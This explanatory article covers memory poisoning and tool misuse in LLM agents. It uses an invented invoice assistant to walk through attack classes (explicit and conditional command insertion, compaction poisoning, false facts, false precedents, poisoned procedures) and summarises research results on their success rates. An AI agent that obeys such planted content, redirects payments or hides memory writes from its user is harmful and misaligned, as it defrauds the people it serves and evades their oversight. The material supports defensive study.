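# Memory Poisoning and Tool Misuse in Autonomous LLM Agents

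## How agents remember, how they act, and where both can go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues the text it is given. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. It reads its input, chooses a next step, calls a tool (a function that searches a mailbox or sends a payment, for example), reads the result, and repeats until the task is done. Many agents also have persistent memory, which is information stored in one session that they can use in later ones. In *LLM agents security duality*, Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) place the shift from static models to such systems in the years from 2020 onward, when developers began to connect models to outside documents and tools.

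Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile content into an agent's persistent memory, or into a collection of texts it searches, so that the content affects what the agent does later. Tool misuse happens when an agent calls a tool it is authorised to use, but for a purpose or with arguments (such as a payee, an amount or an address) that its user did not want. The two are related because an agent often takes the arguments for its tool calls from its memory.

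In machine learning, "poisoning" has long meant corrupting the data on which a model trains. Memory poisoning corrupts an agent's stored memories and leaves the trained model unchanged. John Sotiropoulos, who chairs a widely used list of agent security risks, points out in his slides *Agentic Security* (2026) that companies increasingly adapt agents by giving them memories instead of retraining them. Risks that were once confined to a controlled training pipeline then appear in deployed systems.

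### An invoice assistant over two sessions

In an invented example, a small joinery firm uses an assistant to read its email and pay its invoices. The bookkeeper starts it every Friday. Its five tools search the mailbox, look up suppliers in the accounts, schedule bank transfers, send emails and save notes.

A session begins when an ordinary program that surrounds the model assembles the context window, which is the text the model can consider at one time. The window holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the five tools, and the bookkeeper's request to pay whatever has come due. The model responds with a short structured text naming the mailbox tool and giving some search terms. The program runs the search and adds the emails it finds to the end of the window.

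One of them is an invoice from a timber merchant for £1,840. The model calls the accounts tool, which returns the merchant's bank account, and then outputs a transfer request with a payee, amount and date. The program passes the request to the bank and appends the confirmation. The model never contacts the bank itself; it produces text, and the program turns some of that text into actions.

Before the session closes, the model makes one more call, to the note tool. The merchant bills delivery on a separate sheet, and the bookkeeper has mentioned that she prefers to pay both bills with a single transfer, so the model saves a sentence recording this.

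A week later, the bookkeeper starts a new session. The model hasn't changed and the old context window is gone, so the note is all the assistant has kept from last Friday. The program puts the note into the new window. When the merchant's next invoice comes up, the model looks for the delivery sheet and schedules one transfer, without her having to explain again.

Now suppose the note lists a stranger's bank account as the merchant's. The agent follows the same steps, and the transfer tool works as designed. The bank confirms the transfer and the money goes to the stranger, although nobody has broken into anything on that second Friday.

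### What the store holds

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's memory system as a triple, M = (S, W, R). S is the store. The write function, W: C → S, takes the agent's context and produces a change to the store. The retrieval function, R: Q → P(E), takes a query and returns a subset of the stored entries, possibly empty. Here C is the set of contexts, Q is the set of queries, and P(E) is the set of all subsets of the entries E. On the first Friday, W turned part of the context window into the note about delivery, and R retrieved that note on the second Friday.

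Whatever R returns goes into the context window, and W works from that window, so an entry from one session can be used to write entries in the next. If the assistant later writes itself a summary of how the firm pays its suppliers, the summary may well include a false account number, and deleting the original note would then leave a copy behind.

Content can reach W by several routes, called write channels, including a direct order to save something and an automatic summary of a long session. R also varies widely between systems. Dash and colleagues compare two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes. Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, whatever the session is about. OpenClaw fetches memories only when the model calls a search tool. A false note therefore enters every Hermes session, but enters an OpenClaw session only if the model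 searches and the search finds it.

S also holds different kinds of content. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the surroundings, such as the merchant's account number or a rule that payments above £5,000 need the owner's signature. Experience memory holds records of past tasks and how they turned out, such as a transfer that the bank returned because it had no reference, and a second attempt that went through with one. Procedural memory holds step-by-step instructions that the agent loads when a matching task comes up, such as paying a supplier for the first time.

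Dash and colleagues regard procedural memory as the higher-impact target because a procedure directly governs what the agent executes. A false step in the routine for new suppliers runs for every new supplier, whereas a false fact about one merchant matters only when that merchant sends an invoice, and the model still has to combine it with everything else in the context window. Hermes also revises its procedures after using them, and it treats any step that ran without an error as sound, even if that step transferred money to the wrong account.

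One successful planted procedure can affect more later tasks than a plain command to remember something, but their measurements don't show that planted procedures work more often. On Hermes, planted procedures changed later behaviour in 61.67% of the cases in which the write had succeeded, compared with 86.33% for plain commands. These percentages don't count how many later tasks each success can affect.

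A common way to build R is retrieval-augmented generation, which Xu and colleagues credit to Lewis and colleagues (2020). The system cuts a collection of documents into passages, and a second, smaller model turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. When a query arrives, the system computes its embedding, picks the few passages with the closest embeddings, and pastes them into the context window before the model answers. The collection may be the agent's own notes, a company's manuals or a shared drive. In the last two cases, poisoning can occur even if the agent never writes anything, because anyone who can add a document to the collection can add passages for the model to read.

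### Why reading can amount to taking orders

This is dangerous mainly because the model doesn't reliably treat an email as something to process and the bookkeeper's request as something to obey. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers add markers to show where the system prompt ends and where a tool's output begins, but the markers are themselves tokens. Training makes the model more likely to follow text in one position than in another, but nothing in the mechanism enforces the difference. A database can accept a command and its values separately, so that it never runs a value as a command, but an ordinary LLM has no separate input for data. Xu and colleagues call the resulting failure "instruction boundary collapse", in which the model treats data as instructions.

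Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker who never interacts with the agent hides instructions in content it will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. "Indirect" distinguishes the attack from one in which a user types the manipulative text into the conversation. An attacker could reach the invoice assistant through the small print of an invoice if the model mistook a sentence there for a request from the bookkeeper.

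The bank goes along with it partly because of a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988 and called the confused deputy. Someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program that has it to act on their behalf. In Hardy's example, a compiler (a program that translates source code) had permission to write to the directory where the computer's operators kept their billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission, not the user's.

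Sotiropoulos gives an example of a confused deputy involving two agents. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, and the token leaks to a second agent during a handover, though that agent should have had fewer permissions. An attacker then sends the second agent a crafted request, and it makes a private project public. The joinery firm's case is simpler, since no credential has to leak. The assistant can already order transfers out of the firm's account, so anyone who steers it can do the same, including a supplier with no access to the account. Least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions its current task needs, limits how much access an attacker can gain through a confused deputy.

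The comparison with Hardy's compiler is imperfect because an LLM agent has an additional weakness. The compiler could distinguish its user's input; its error was about whose authority it was using. An LLM agent can make the same error, but Dash and colleagues add that a model working from a context window of mixed material also cannot reliably identify the source of a particular statement.

### When the false content outlives the session

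An injected instruction that never reaches the memory store works only while it is in the context window. If the assistant reads a hostile email on Friday, it may do serious damage, but the email won't be in next Friday's context window unless the attacker gets it in front of the model again. With memory poisoning, as Dash and colleagues stress, one successful write is enough, and the agent then puts the content back into its own context.

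The stored content also doesn't have to look like an instruction. An invoice assistant should save a supplier's account number, so a sentence giving one is harmful only if the number is false. When R later returns that sentence, the email it came from is gone, and the sentence appears among the agent's own notes.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2025), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, treats memory poisoning and tool misuse as separate entries in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released on December 9, 2025. In the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that under tool misuse (ASI02), agents "bent legitimate tools into destructive outputs", while memory and context poisoning (ASI06) "reshaped behaviour long after the initial interaction".

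A figure marked "Release Candidate" in Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides gives fuller definitions. In it, tool misuse means that agents "misuse legitimate tools using prompt manipulation or privilege control", with results such as leaked data, unsafe operations or hijacked workflows. Memory poisoning means that adversaries tamper with retrieval stores, memory or context windows to "plant false knowledge", skew the agent's reasoning or trigger hidden or dangerous behaviour, and the effect can carry over into other sessions and agents.

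OWASP's memory entry includes context windows, which makes it broader than the usage of Dash and colleagues, who reserve the term for content that enters long-term memory. The broader sense covers some attacks that end with the session. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of the memory entry emphasizes persistence, describing how the attacker moves from influencing one response to influencing future reasoning.

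Having a human approve each payment does not necessarily stop a memory poisoning attack. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, an AI assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements. A poisoned memory entry had influenced that verification, so the finance operator reviews a distorted account of the evidence and approves a fraudulent payment.

### Four rates, and one abbreviation to distrust

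An attack through memory can fail at several points, so there are several ways to measure how often it succeeds. The write rate is the share of attempts in which the false content enters the store. The retrieval rate is the share of later sessions in which a stored false entry enters the model's context. The use rate is the share of cases in which the false entry changes behaviour, and it means little without knowing whether those cases are all successful writes or only those in which the entry was also retrieved. The end-to-end rate is the share of all attempts in which the false content is stored, retrieved and changes the agent's action.

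Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 firms run the same invoice assistant and each receives one misleading email. At 30 of them, the assistant saves the false account number to its memory store, so the write rate is 30%. In a later session, the assistant retrieves the saved entry half the time, and when it does, the entry redirects a payment 40% of the time. The use rate is then 40% given that the entry was retrieved, but 20% given only that it was written. The end-to-end rate for one later session is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6%.

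But the entry stays in the store. Let w be the write rate, r the retrieval rate, and u the use rate conditional on retrieval. If sessions were independent, the chance that an attempt had succeeded at least once after n sessions would be w × (1 − (1 − r × u)^n). That chance rises from 6% after one Friday to about 20% after five, and with more Fridays it approaches but never exceeds the write rate of 30%. Assuming independence favours the attacker, because a model that ignores an odd account number once will probably ignore it again, and the real merchant will eventually ask about the money. Still, a low success rate for a single session can understate what a stored entry does over a month.

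Published figures are hard to compare because papers use the same abbreviation for different quantities. In prompt injection tests such as AgentDojo, the attack success rate (ASR) counts cases in which injected text hijacks the agent's actions in the same session. Dash and colleagues use ASR for cases in which malicious content reached the memory store, whether or not the agent ever acted on it. Their "retrieval success rate" (RSR) measures use rather than retrieval. It is the share of successful writes after which the agent's later response reflected the planted content. A low RSR for OpenClaw could therefore mean either that the model failed to fetch the entry or that it fetched the entry and ignored it.

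Their results for OpenClaw show that comparing attacks by a single rate can mislead. One attack hides a plain command to remember something, and another hides a command that takes effect only after the user gives an ordinary affirmative reply. The plain command had a write rate of 18.25%, compared with 67.89% for the conditional one. But once written to memory, the plain command changed later behaviour in 44.23% of cases, compared with only 13.79% for the conditional one. Multiplying the two rates for each attack gives end-to-end rates of about 8% for the plain command and 9% for the conditional one. On Hermes, the same calculation gives about 37% and 70%, so the conditional command is more effective there.

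Even these products somewhat overstate the attacker's chances, because the follow-up request in each test concerned the same subject as the planted entry. An invoice assistant with a false note about a timber merchant may go weeks without a request involving that merchant.

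## How false content gets written into memory

An attacker must get a false account number into the assistant's memory before the number can redirect a payment. How easily they can do this depends first on their access.

An attacker with direct access to the memory store can add a false entry by editing the assistant's notes or the database behind them. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) points out that AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, assumes this access. Its success then depends on whether the agent retrieves the entry and acts on it.

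An ordinary user has less access, but may not need more if the agent keeps one memory for all users. A hospital's agent might save every question it answers about patient records, because a query that worked for one nurse is a useful example when another asks something similar. Anyone who can question the agent can then leave records that shape its answers to their colleagues. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks from this position and argues that shared memory is common in existing agent frameworks.

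An outsider can't use the agent and can only send or publish text that it may read. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), which covers agents such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, assumes an attacker who cannot question the agent, see its output, or reach its memory, system prompt or settings. Anyone who knows the joinery firm's email address is in this position. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, distinguish strangers, who have only public information, from vendors, contractors and employees, who know colleagues' names and current projects and so can write a more convincing message.

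Torres and her or his co-authors would set the first two positions aside as impractical.

Torres and colleagues argue that, for a personal assistant, either one would require a break-in or the user's own credentials. Dong and colleagues had already argued that even where each user has a separate memory, hijacking an account is far more feasible than obtaining a developer's privileges. The two groups disagree partly because they have different agents in mind, since a hospital's shared agent has hundreds of legitimate users and the bookkeeper's assistant has one.

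An attacker can poison an agent's memory without writing to it directly. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning over a series of sessions, the attacker alters only the result of one of the agent's actions, such as the text of an email. The attack works only if the agent's own update routine saves the false content to memory when the session ends.

### Four write channels

Dash and colleagues identify four channels for writing to memory, classified by what starts a write and who decides what it contains. They leave out attackers with direct access and agents with shared memory, so the channels describe what an outsider can exploit. Each channel has a trigger and a decision function, φ: C → {0, 1}, which takes the context and returns 1 if the write goes ahead.

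The simplest channel is an explicit instruction in the context that tells the agent to save something, which the agent then saves as worded. This is the intended behavior when a bookkeeper asks the assistant to remember that she pays on Fridays. But the model may mistake a sentence in an email for an instruction from her, the same weakness that prompt injection generally exploits.

Under a standing write policy, an agent can save information without being explicitly told to. The system prompt describes the kind of information to keep, and the model checks whatever it reads against that description, then decides whether to store it and in what words. A vague description can let false content in. The OpenClaw version that Dash and colleagues examined used broad criteria of relevance and importance, which a supplier's bank details meet even when they are incorrect.

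Agents also write to memory when the context window fills up or a session ends. They condense the history into a summary, a step called compaction, and save it. The model selects what to keep by following a summarisation prompt, which typically includes no instruction to separate what the user said from text in a stranger's email. An outsider can also influence when compaction happens by sending a message long enough to fill the window while the false content is still in it.

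In the last channel, the agent saves the steps of a finished task as a procedure. It may do this after an unfamiliar workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a plain success, and it judges for itself whether the steps are worth reusing. Hermes does not inspect the procedure before storing it, so a step that came from an attacker's document is saved with the legitimate ones. Unlike a standing policy, which is triggered by what the agent reads, this channel is triggered by what the agent has just done.

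Dash and colleagues count nine vulnerabilities across these channels: two in the model, two in the wording of prompts and five in the surrounding system. Much of the problem would therefore remain even if the model never mistook an email for an instruction. It could read a false account number, correctly recognise it as a statement by a supplier, and save it because the policy is to save supplier details.

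### Six attacks on the invoice assistant

Dash and colleagues count a write as successful if the memory store afterwards contains the attacker's intended content or a paraphrase of it. They describe six classes of attack.

In explicit command insertion, external content contains an instruction to save something to the assistant's memory. For example, the small print of an invoice might include an instruction to record a new account number for a timber merchant.

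In conditional command insertion, the inserted command takes effect only after the user gives a common affirmative reply. The assistant might ask the bookkeeper whether to go ahead with an invoice, and her "yes" would also make it save the false account number.

Salience-driven compaction poisoning works by repeating a false claim, because a summarising model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. For example, a long statement of account could mention the merchant's supposed change of bank in several places, and the assistant would include it in its summary.

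In policy-conformant fact injection, the attacker supplies a false statement of the kind the agent is supposed to keep, without any instruction. For example, a covering letter could list the stranger's account as the merchant's, and the assistant would save it with the other supplier details.

In false precedent insertion, an attacker writes content that imitates the agent's records of past work, with a task, a method and a good outcome. For example, an attachment could resemble the log of an earlier payment run in which a transfer to a stranger's account succeeded.

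In skill-procedure insertion, an attacker adds a harmful step to a task that the agent carries out and then saves as a procedure. For example, a new supplier's registration instructions might include sending the firm's payment records to an outside address, and the agent could save that step as part of its routine for every new supplier.

Dash and colleagues call the first three "strong-signal" attacks because their payloads carry patterns that a classifier could look for. The other three are "weak-signal" attacks, whose text resembles legitimate business content. The difference matters for the joinery firm because a genuine notice of new bank details and a fraudulent one can be identical except for the account number.

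### Results on OpenClaw and Hermes

To measure these attacks, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a set of 3,240 attack cases. Five classes have 600 cases each, and the sixth, skill-procedure insertion, has 240. Those 240 are all for Hermes because OpenClaw doesn't automatically turn finished tasks into procedures. The cases cover email, files, calendars, web browsing, Slack messaging, running code and invoking saved skills.

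In each case, the agent performed a task on material that included the payload. The researchers then inspected the agent's memory store, started a new session and made a related request. A second language model judged whether the stored entry matched the attacker's aim and whether the later response reflected it. The researchers checked a random sample of the second model's judgements by hand. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, with default prompts and memory settings.

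The table gives the write rate, the use rate among successful writes, and the product of the two, all in per cent. Dash and colleagues report the two rates, and the products are calculated from them.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used once written | OpenClaw: both | Hermes: written | Hermes: used once written | Hermes: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25 | 44.23 | 8.1 | 42.67 | 86.33 | 36.8 |
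| Conditional command | 67.89 | 13.79 | 9.4 | 76.00 | 92.76 | 70.5 |
| Salience-driven compaction | 45.10 | 11.31 | 5.1 | 85.17 | 69.86 | 59.5 |
| Policy-conformant fact | 8.33 | 5.93 | 0.5 | 64.50 | 42.12 | 27.2 |
| False precedent | 31.67 | 11.72 | 3.7 | 73.33 | 35.45 | 26.0 |
| Skill procedure | – | – | – | 58.33 | 61.67 | 36.0 |
| Average of classes | 34.25 | 17.40 | 5.3 | 66.67 | 64.70 | 42.7 |

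Conditional commands reach the memory stores of OpenClaw and Hermes at fairly similar rates, but their end-to-end success rates are about 9% on OpenClaw and 70% on Hermes. Nearly all of that difference arises after the commands are stored.

OpenClaw stored 8.33% of false facts stated without a command, while Hermes stored 64.50%. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's more permissive write policy, which leaves more to the model's judgement and leads to more frequent writes. Hermes also compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold that hostile content can reach quickly.

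They attribute the gap in use rates to how the agents access memory: Hermes loads it automatically, while OpenClaw has to search for it. This fits the averages, but loading an entry doesn't guarantee that the model acts on it. On Hermes, planted conditional commands changed 92.76% of later responses, while planted precedents changed only 35.45%. The model seems to give much more weight to some kinds of entry than to others, even when all of them are in its context.

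Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to poison. Their evidence for a general rule is weak because they compared only two agents, which differ in several respects. Both ran with their default settings, so the results cannot show how much safer Hermes would become if its developers tightened only the write policy.

The benchmark also simplifies how an attack arrives. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers supplied the payload as a labelled block next to the user's request and told the agent to treat it as untrusted. A deployed assistant would find the email by calling its mailbox tool, perhaps without any such warning, so these rates could be too low. They could also be too high, because the payload was certain to reach the model, whereas a real assistant might never open the message. Dash and colleagues list this simplification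 as a limitation, along with their use of a single model. The rates may well differ on other models.

### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary questions

In Dong and colleagues' MINJA attack, the attacker uses the agent like any other user and lets it save the conversation, so no hostile email is needed.

Some agents store each past question with the reasoning they used to answer it. When given a new question, they retrieve the most similar records and imitate them. An attacker might want questions about patient A answered with patient B's data. The ideal record for this attack pairs an ordinary question about A with reasoning that switches to B. An attacker with only ordinary user access can write the question but not the reasoning, so they have to get the agent to produce it.

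MINJA does this by adding a false explanation to the question, which leads the agent to include the switch from A to B in its own reasoning. Dong and colleagues call this part of the reasoning a bridging step. The attacker shortens the explanation in later questions, but the agent keeps making the switch because it imitates its earlier records. The last records contain an innocent-looking question and a false step that the agent appears to have worked out for itself. If several small firms shared the invoice assistant and its memory, a user at one firm could leave records that send another firm's payments to the wrong supplier.

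Dong and colleagues tested three agents, one for shopping, one for querying patient records and one for answering multiple-choice questions. They ran all three on GPT-4 and two of them on GPT-4o as well. On average, the agent produced the false reasoning the attacker wanted for 98.2% of the attack questions, a measure they call the injection success rate. After the attack, 76.8% of the victims' questions received the targeted false reasoning. On MIMIC-III, a database of patient records, the two rates were 95.6% and 57.0%.

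The first figure partly reflects how these agents store their work. The patient-record and multiple-choice agents saved every exchange, so false reasoning went into memory as soon as the agent produced it. The attacker had 10 or 15 attack questions to establish each false association before the researchers started counting, so the second figure isn't an end-to-end rate per attempt.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) calls the conditions of those experiments idealised. The patient-record agent began with four saved records and the other agents with none. An agent in a working hospital would have accumulated many, including correct ones about the patient under attack.

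A repeat of the attack on a patient-record agent used one pair of patients and 50 versions of the false explanation. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory started with six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rate fell to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and zero on Llama.

Llama's injection rate stayed near 100% throughout, so the false records were still entering memory, but the model followed the correct examples beside them. On GPT-4o-mini, the reported injection rate fell to 26.67%. Sunil and colleagues attribute this drop to the agent no longer selecting the false records for its context, so the figure reflects retrieval as well as writing to memory.

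Doubling the attack questions from two to four made no significant difference, but having the agent retrieve ten records at a time instead of three did, raising the success rate again to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and 27.27% on Llama. Sunil and colleagues think a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack this way.

Their evidence for that is limited. They tested a single pair of patients and gave the attacker two to four questions instead of 15. Their agent also chose records by edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another), while Dong and colleagues' agents compared embeddings. Edit distance favours a legitimate record that repeats the patient's number in similar wording, so an agent that compares meanings might have selected different records.

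Dong and colleagues had also varied the amount of legitimate material. When they raised the number of benign questions from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, from 95.6% to 88.9% on eICU (another database of patient records), and only from 98.9% to 97.8% in the shopping test. They suggest that MIMIC-III questions are so similar to one another that the false records lose their advantage in retrieval. But none of their benign questions concerned the targeted patient or product, and Sunil and colleagues found that two benign records about the target were enough to change the outcome. Together, the two studies suggest that a larger store offers uneven protection, and that correct records about the same subject may offer more.

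An attacker may not need any single record to be false. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* describes EvoBreak, an attack that works through several tasks, each leaving an experience in memory that looks harmless by itself but causes harm when combined with the others. MINJA, by contrast, leaves a record with a false step that a careful reader could find.

### One email to a personal assistant

The bookkeeper's assistant has a single user, so an attacker would more likely send it an email. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sends one message and receives no feedback. The attacker knows roughly how such agents work but not which model this one uses or what it has stored. The attack succeeds only if the agent stores a false memory from the email, does not reveal this in its reply to the user, and acts differently in a later session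 because of that memory.

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called WhisperBench, which uses a working mail server to deliver a hostile email to an inbox that also contains harmless messages. Its 108 cases include false facts and false preferences, with consequences ranging from financial loss to health risks. The agent processes the inbox in one session, and in a later session the user makes an ordinary request that the false memory might affect. The researchers used 52 cases to develop their attack, MemGhost, and kept the other 56 for testing.

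MemGhost met all three conditions in 87.5% of the test cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK with Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from background runs, in which the agent checks the inbox on a schedule and may not report to the user. When the user asked the agent to process the inbox, the success rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. The lower rates are more relevant to the joinery firm, because the bookkeeper starts each session herself.

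The selection of cases also favours the attack. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 candidates, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 that produced the intended harm. The benchmark therefore measures how often an email plants a memory already known to work on that agent, and it can't be used to estimate how often an arbitrary false memory would have an effect.

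Even so, the results make the low OpenClaw rates in MPBench less reassuring. MemGhost got its false memory into OpenClaw's store in 96.4% of background runs, compared with MPBench's average write rate of 34.25%. The model and payloads were different, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. But in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, five simpler hand-written attacks never succeeded end to end on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, so an agent that resists crude attacks may still be vulnerable to a more carefully crafted email.

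Hermes was also no longer clearly the weaker agent. With GPT-5.4 and background runs, MemGhost succeeded in 82.1% of cases on Hermes, slightly below its rate on OpenClaw. One reason may be where the memory is stored. Zhang and colleagues say that agents like OpenClaw load some core memory files into every session, whereas Dash and colleagues' explanation for OpenClaw's low use rate depends on the agent having to search for its memories.

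The full attack succeeded much less often when the user's request to process the inbox also asked the agent to say what it had checked and done. With that question added, it succeeded in 1.8% of cases on OpenClaw and 23.2% on the Claude Code SDK with Sonnet 4.6. The agents still wrote the false memory in 67.9% and 33.9% of cases, respectively, so most of the improvement on OpenClaw came from the agent disclosing the write. For the disclosure to help, the bookkeeper would have to read the answer, notice the odd entry and delete it.

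Torres and colleagues report still higher write rates for GhostWriter, their email attack on personal assistants. Across five agent designs and four models, about 98% of attempts put the payload into memory, and about 60% of the poisoned memories later affected the agent's behaviour. In one example, the attacker emails the assistant a false new address for a colleague, and the assistant later sends that colleague's mail to the attacker. The agents' design helps explain the high write rate. They process each incoming message automatically and tend to retain every interaction, so an attacker hardly needs to persuade them to save anything.

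### Web pages that an agent reads

Many more strangers can attack an agent that browses the web, although they must wait for it to visit the right page. In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this attack on agents using Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. The agent reads a hostile page during a harmless task, and its ordinary update routine stores part of the page in memory. The stored text then leads to an unauthorised tool call in a later task on another subject.

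Yang and colleagues tried two kinds of memory. The first, a sliding window, keeps recent history and drops the oldest part when it runs out of room, so an ordinary injected instruction soon disappears. Their injected instruction made the agent keep returning to the hostile page, so the text entered the window again each time and remained there throughout the 20 or so later rounds.

The second was a searchable store of 3,000 entries. The researchers put the agent through 300 rounds of tasks designed to bring it to the hostile page, and about 240 copies of the payload accumulated in the store. Torres and colleagues object that simple removal of duplicates would defeat this attack. The objection is fair, and it also limits how far the experiment supports Yang and colleagues' claim that one exposure can be enough. They illustrate that claim with invented cases in healthcare and shopping but give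 no success rates for them.

Yang and colleagues found that the attack's success depended on how the agent processed its history before storing it. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent kept the raw text, about 12% when it wrote a reflection instead, and between 3% and 15% when it extracted refined lessons. Rewriting apparently discarded much of the injected text as noise. The researchers don't consider this an adequate defence, because an agent that turns even a few hostile instructions into lasting rules is still unsafe.

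Summarising may remove an attack written for raw history but preserve one written for summaries. Yang and colleagues' payload was a long set of commands that a summary could easily drop, while Dash and colleagues repeated a short claim so that a summary would keep it. In MPBench, the attack aimed at summaries had the highest write rate of any attack tested on Hermes, 85.17%.

*Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examines eTAMP, a related attack on web agents that store past interactions to personalise later tasks. The attacker needs no access to the memory. According to *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions*, an AlgeriaTech news article on the research, viewing a single manipulated product page can be enough, and the planted content can take effect later on a different website. For the invoice assistant, this would be like reading one supplier's online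 catalogue and mishandling a payment on the bank's site weeks later.

Promptfoo's *Observation Poisons Agent Memory*, an entry in a catalogue of published attacks, reports tests on two sets of simulated websites, WebArena and VisualWebArena, with six models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. The agents stored their raw histories, the form of memory in which Yang and colleagues' attack worked best. AlgeriaTech also reports that agents became up to eight times more susceptible when clicks failed or text arrived garbled. If that holds outside simulated sites, an attacker who controls a page could make the attack more likely to succeed by making the page malfunction.

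## How a poisoned entry is retrieved

A false note in the joinery firm's memory store can't redirect a payment until the retrieval function copies it into the context window. Whether the function retrieves the note depends largely on the other entries in the store.

### From text to a ranked list

Many stores rank their entries by comparing embeddings. Each embedding is a vector, an ordered list of several hundred numbers or more. The system compares the query's vector q with the vector e of each entry, often by cosine similarity:

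cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (‖q‖ × ‖e‖)

The top line is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Some systems skip the division and rank by the dot product alone.

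The system sorts the entries by score and copies the top k into the context window. Unless the developer sets a minimum score, it returns k entries even if they match poorly.

This calculation does not check whether an entry is true. A note with the timber merchant's real account number and a note with a stranger's number will have almost identical embeddings because they are about the same thing. Some systems also score entries on keyword overlap, recency and importance, as Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mention in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. A bonus for recency would favour a freshly planted note over an old, correct one. Some proposed defences weight entries by trust.

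Whether a poisoned entry is retrieved also depends on the query. The agents in *MemoryDojo* search once, before each session, using the user's request. If the invoice assistant did that, its query would be the bookkeeper's instruction to pay whatever has come due, which has little in common with a note about one merchant. If the model instead writes its own query after opening the invoice, the query will probably name the merchant, and a false note about that merchant will rank much higher.

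### A store of five notes

Suppose the assistant has opened a £6,200 invoice from the timber merchant and searches its notes to check whether the payment needs a signature. The store holds five notes, k is 2, and the similarity scores are invented for this example.

| Note | True or false | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| The timber merchant's invoices never need a signature | False | 0.91 |
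| The timber merchant bills delivery on a separate sheet | True | 0.84 |
| Payments above £5,000 need the owner's signature | True | 0.79 |
| The bookkeeper pays invoices on Fridays | True | 0.58 |
| The workshop closes for two weeks in August | True | 0.22 |

Before the attack, the search would have returned the note about delivery and the rule about the owner's signature. The false note now ranks first and moves the real rule to third, so the search no longer returns it. The model receives a false rule and a harmless remark about delivery, with no sign that a contrary rule exists. The false note has an advantage because it names the merchant, whereas the real rule applies to every supplier and does not mention any by name.

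Two true notes are then added. One records that the owner signed the same merchant's £5,600 invoice in March (0.94), and the other that the merchant's large invoices go to the owner for signature (0.96). These fill both places, so the false note is no longer retrieved, although its score is unchanged. A hundred notes about van insurance would not have displaced it, because they would all have scored lower.

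The false note is still in the store, however. With k set to 3, retrieval would return it again, alongside two notes that contradict it. An attacker who could plant several versions of it might also retake both places from those notes.

### Two conditions for a planted text

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) set two conditions for a planted text. The retrieval condition requires it to be among the k texts that the system fetches for the target question. The generation condition requires it to then lead the model to the attacker's answer, which the researchers checked by giving a model the planted text as its only context. The conditions can conflict, since a copy of the question would match it perfectly but contain no answer. The researchers therefore gave each planted text two parts, one to resemble the question and one to contain the false answer.

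They tested this on three collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts, drawn from Wikipedia and the web. For each collection they picked 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and planted five texts per question. The attacker could add texts but could not read the collection or query the retriever or the answering model. With k = 5 and Google's PaLM 2 answering, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% of those from HotpotQA and 91% of those from MS-MARCO.

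Testing each part alone showed that the conditions are separate. With only the part that resembled the question, the system fetched the planted texts almost every time but gave the attacker's answer to 2–6% of questions. With only the false statement, the attack succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions, 57% on MS-MARCO and 100% on HotpotQA. A plain false statement about the right subject can evidently rank high enough without special wording, which is a problem for a firm whose notes are mostly plain statements about suppliers.

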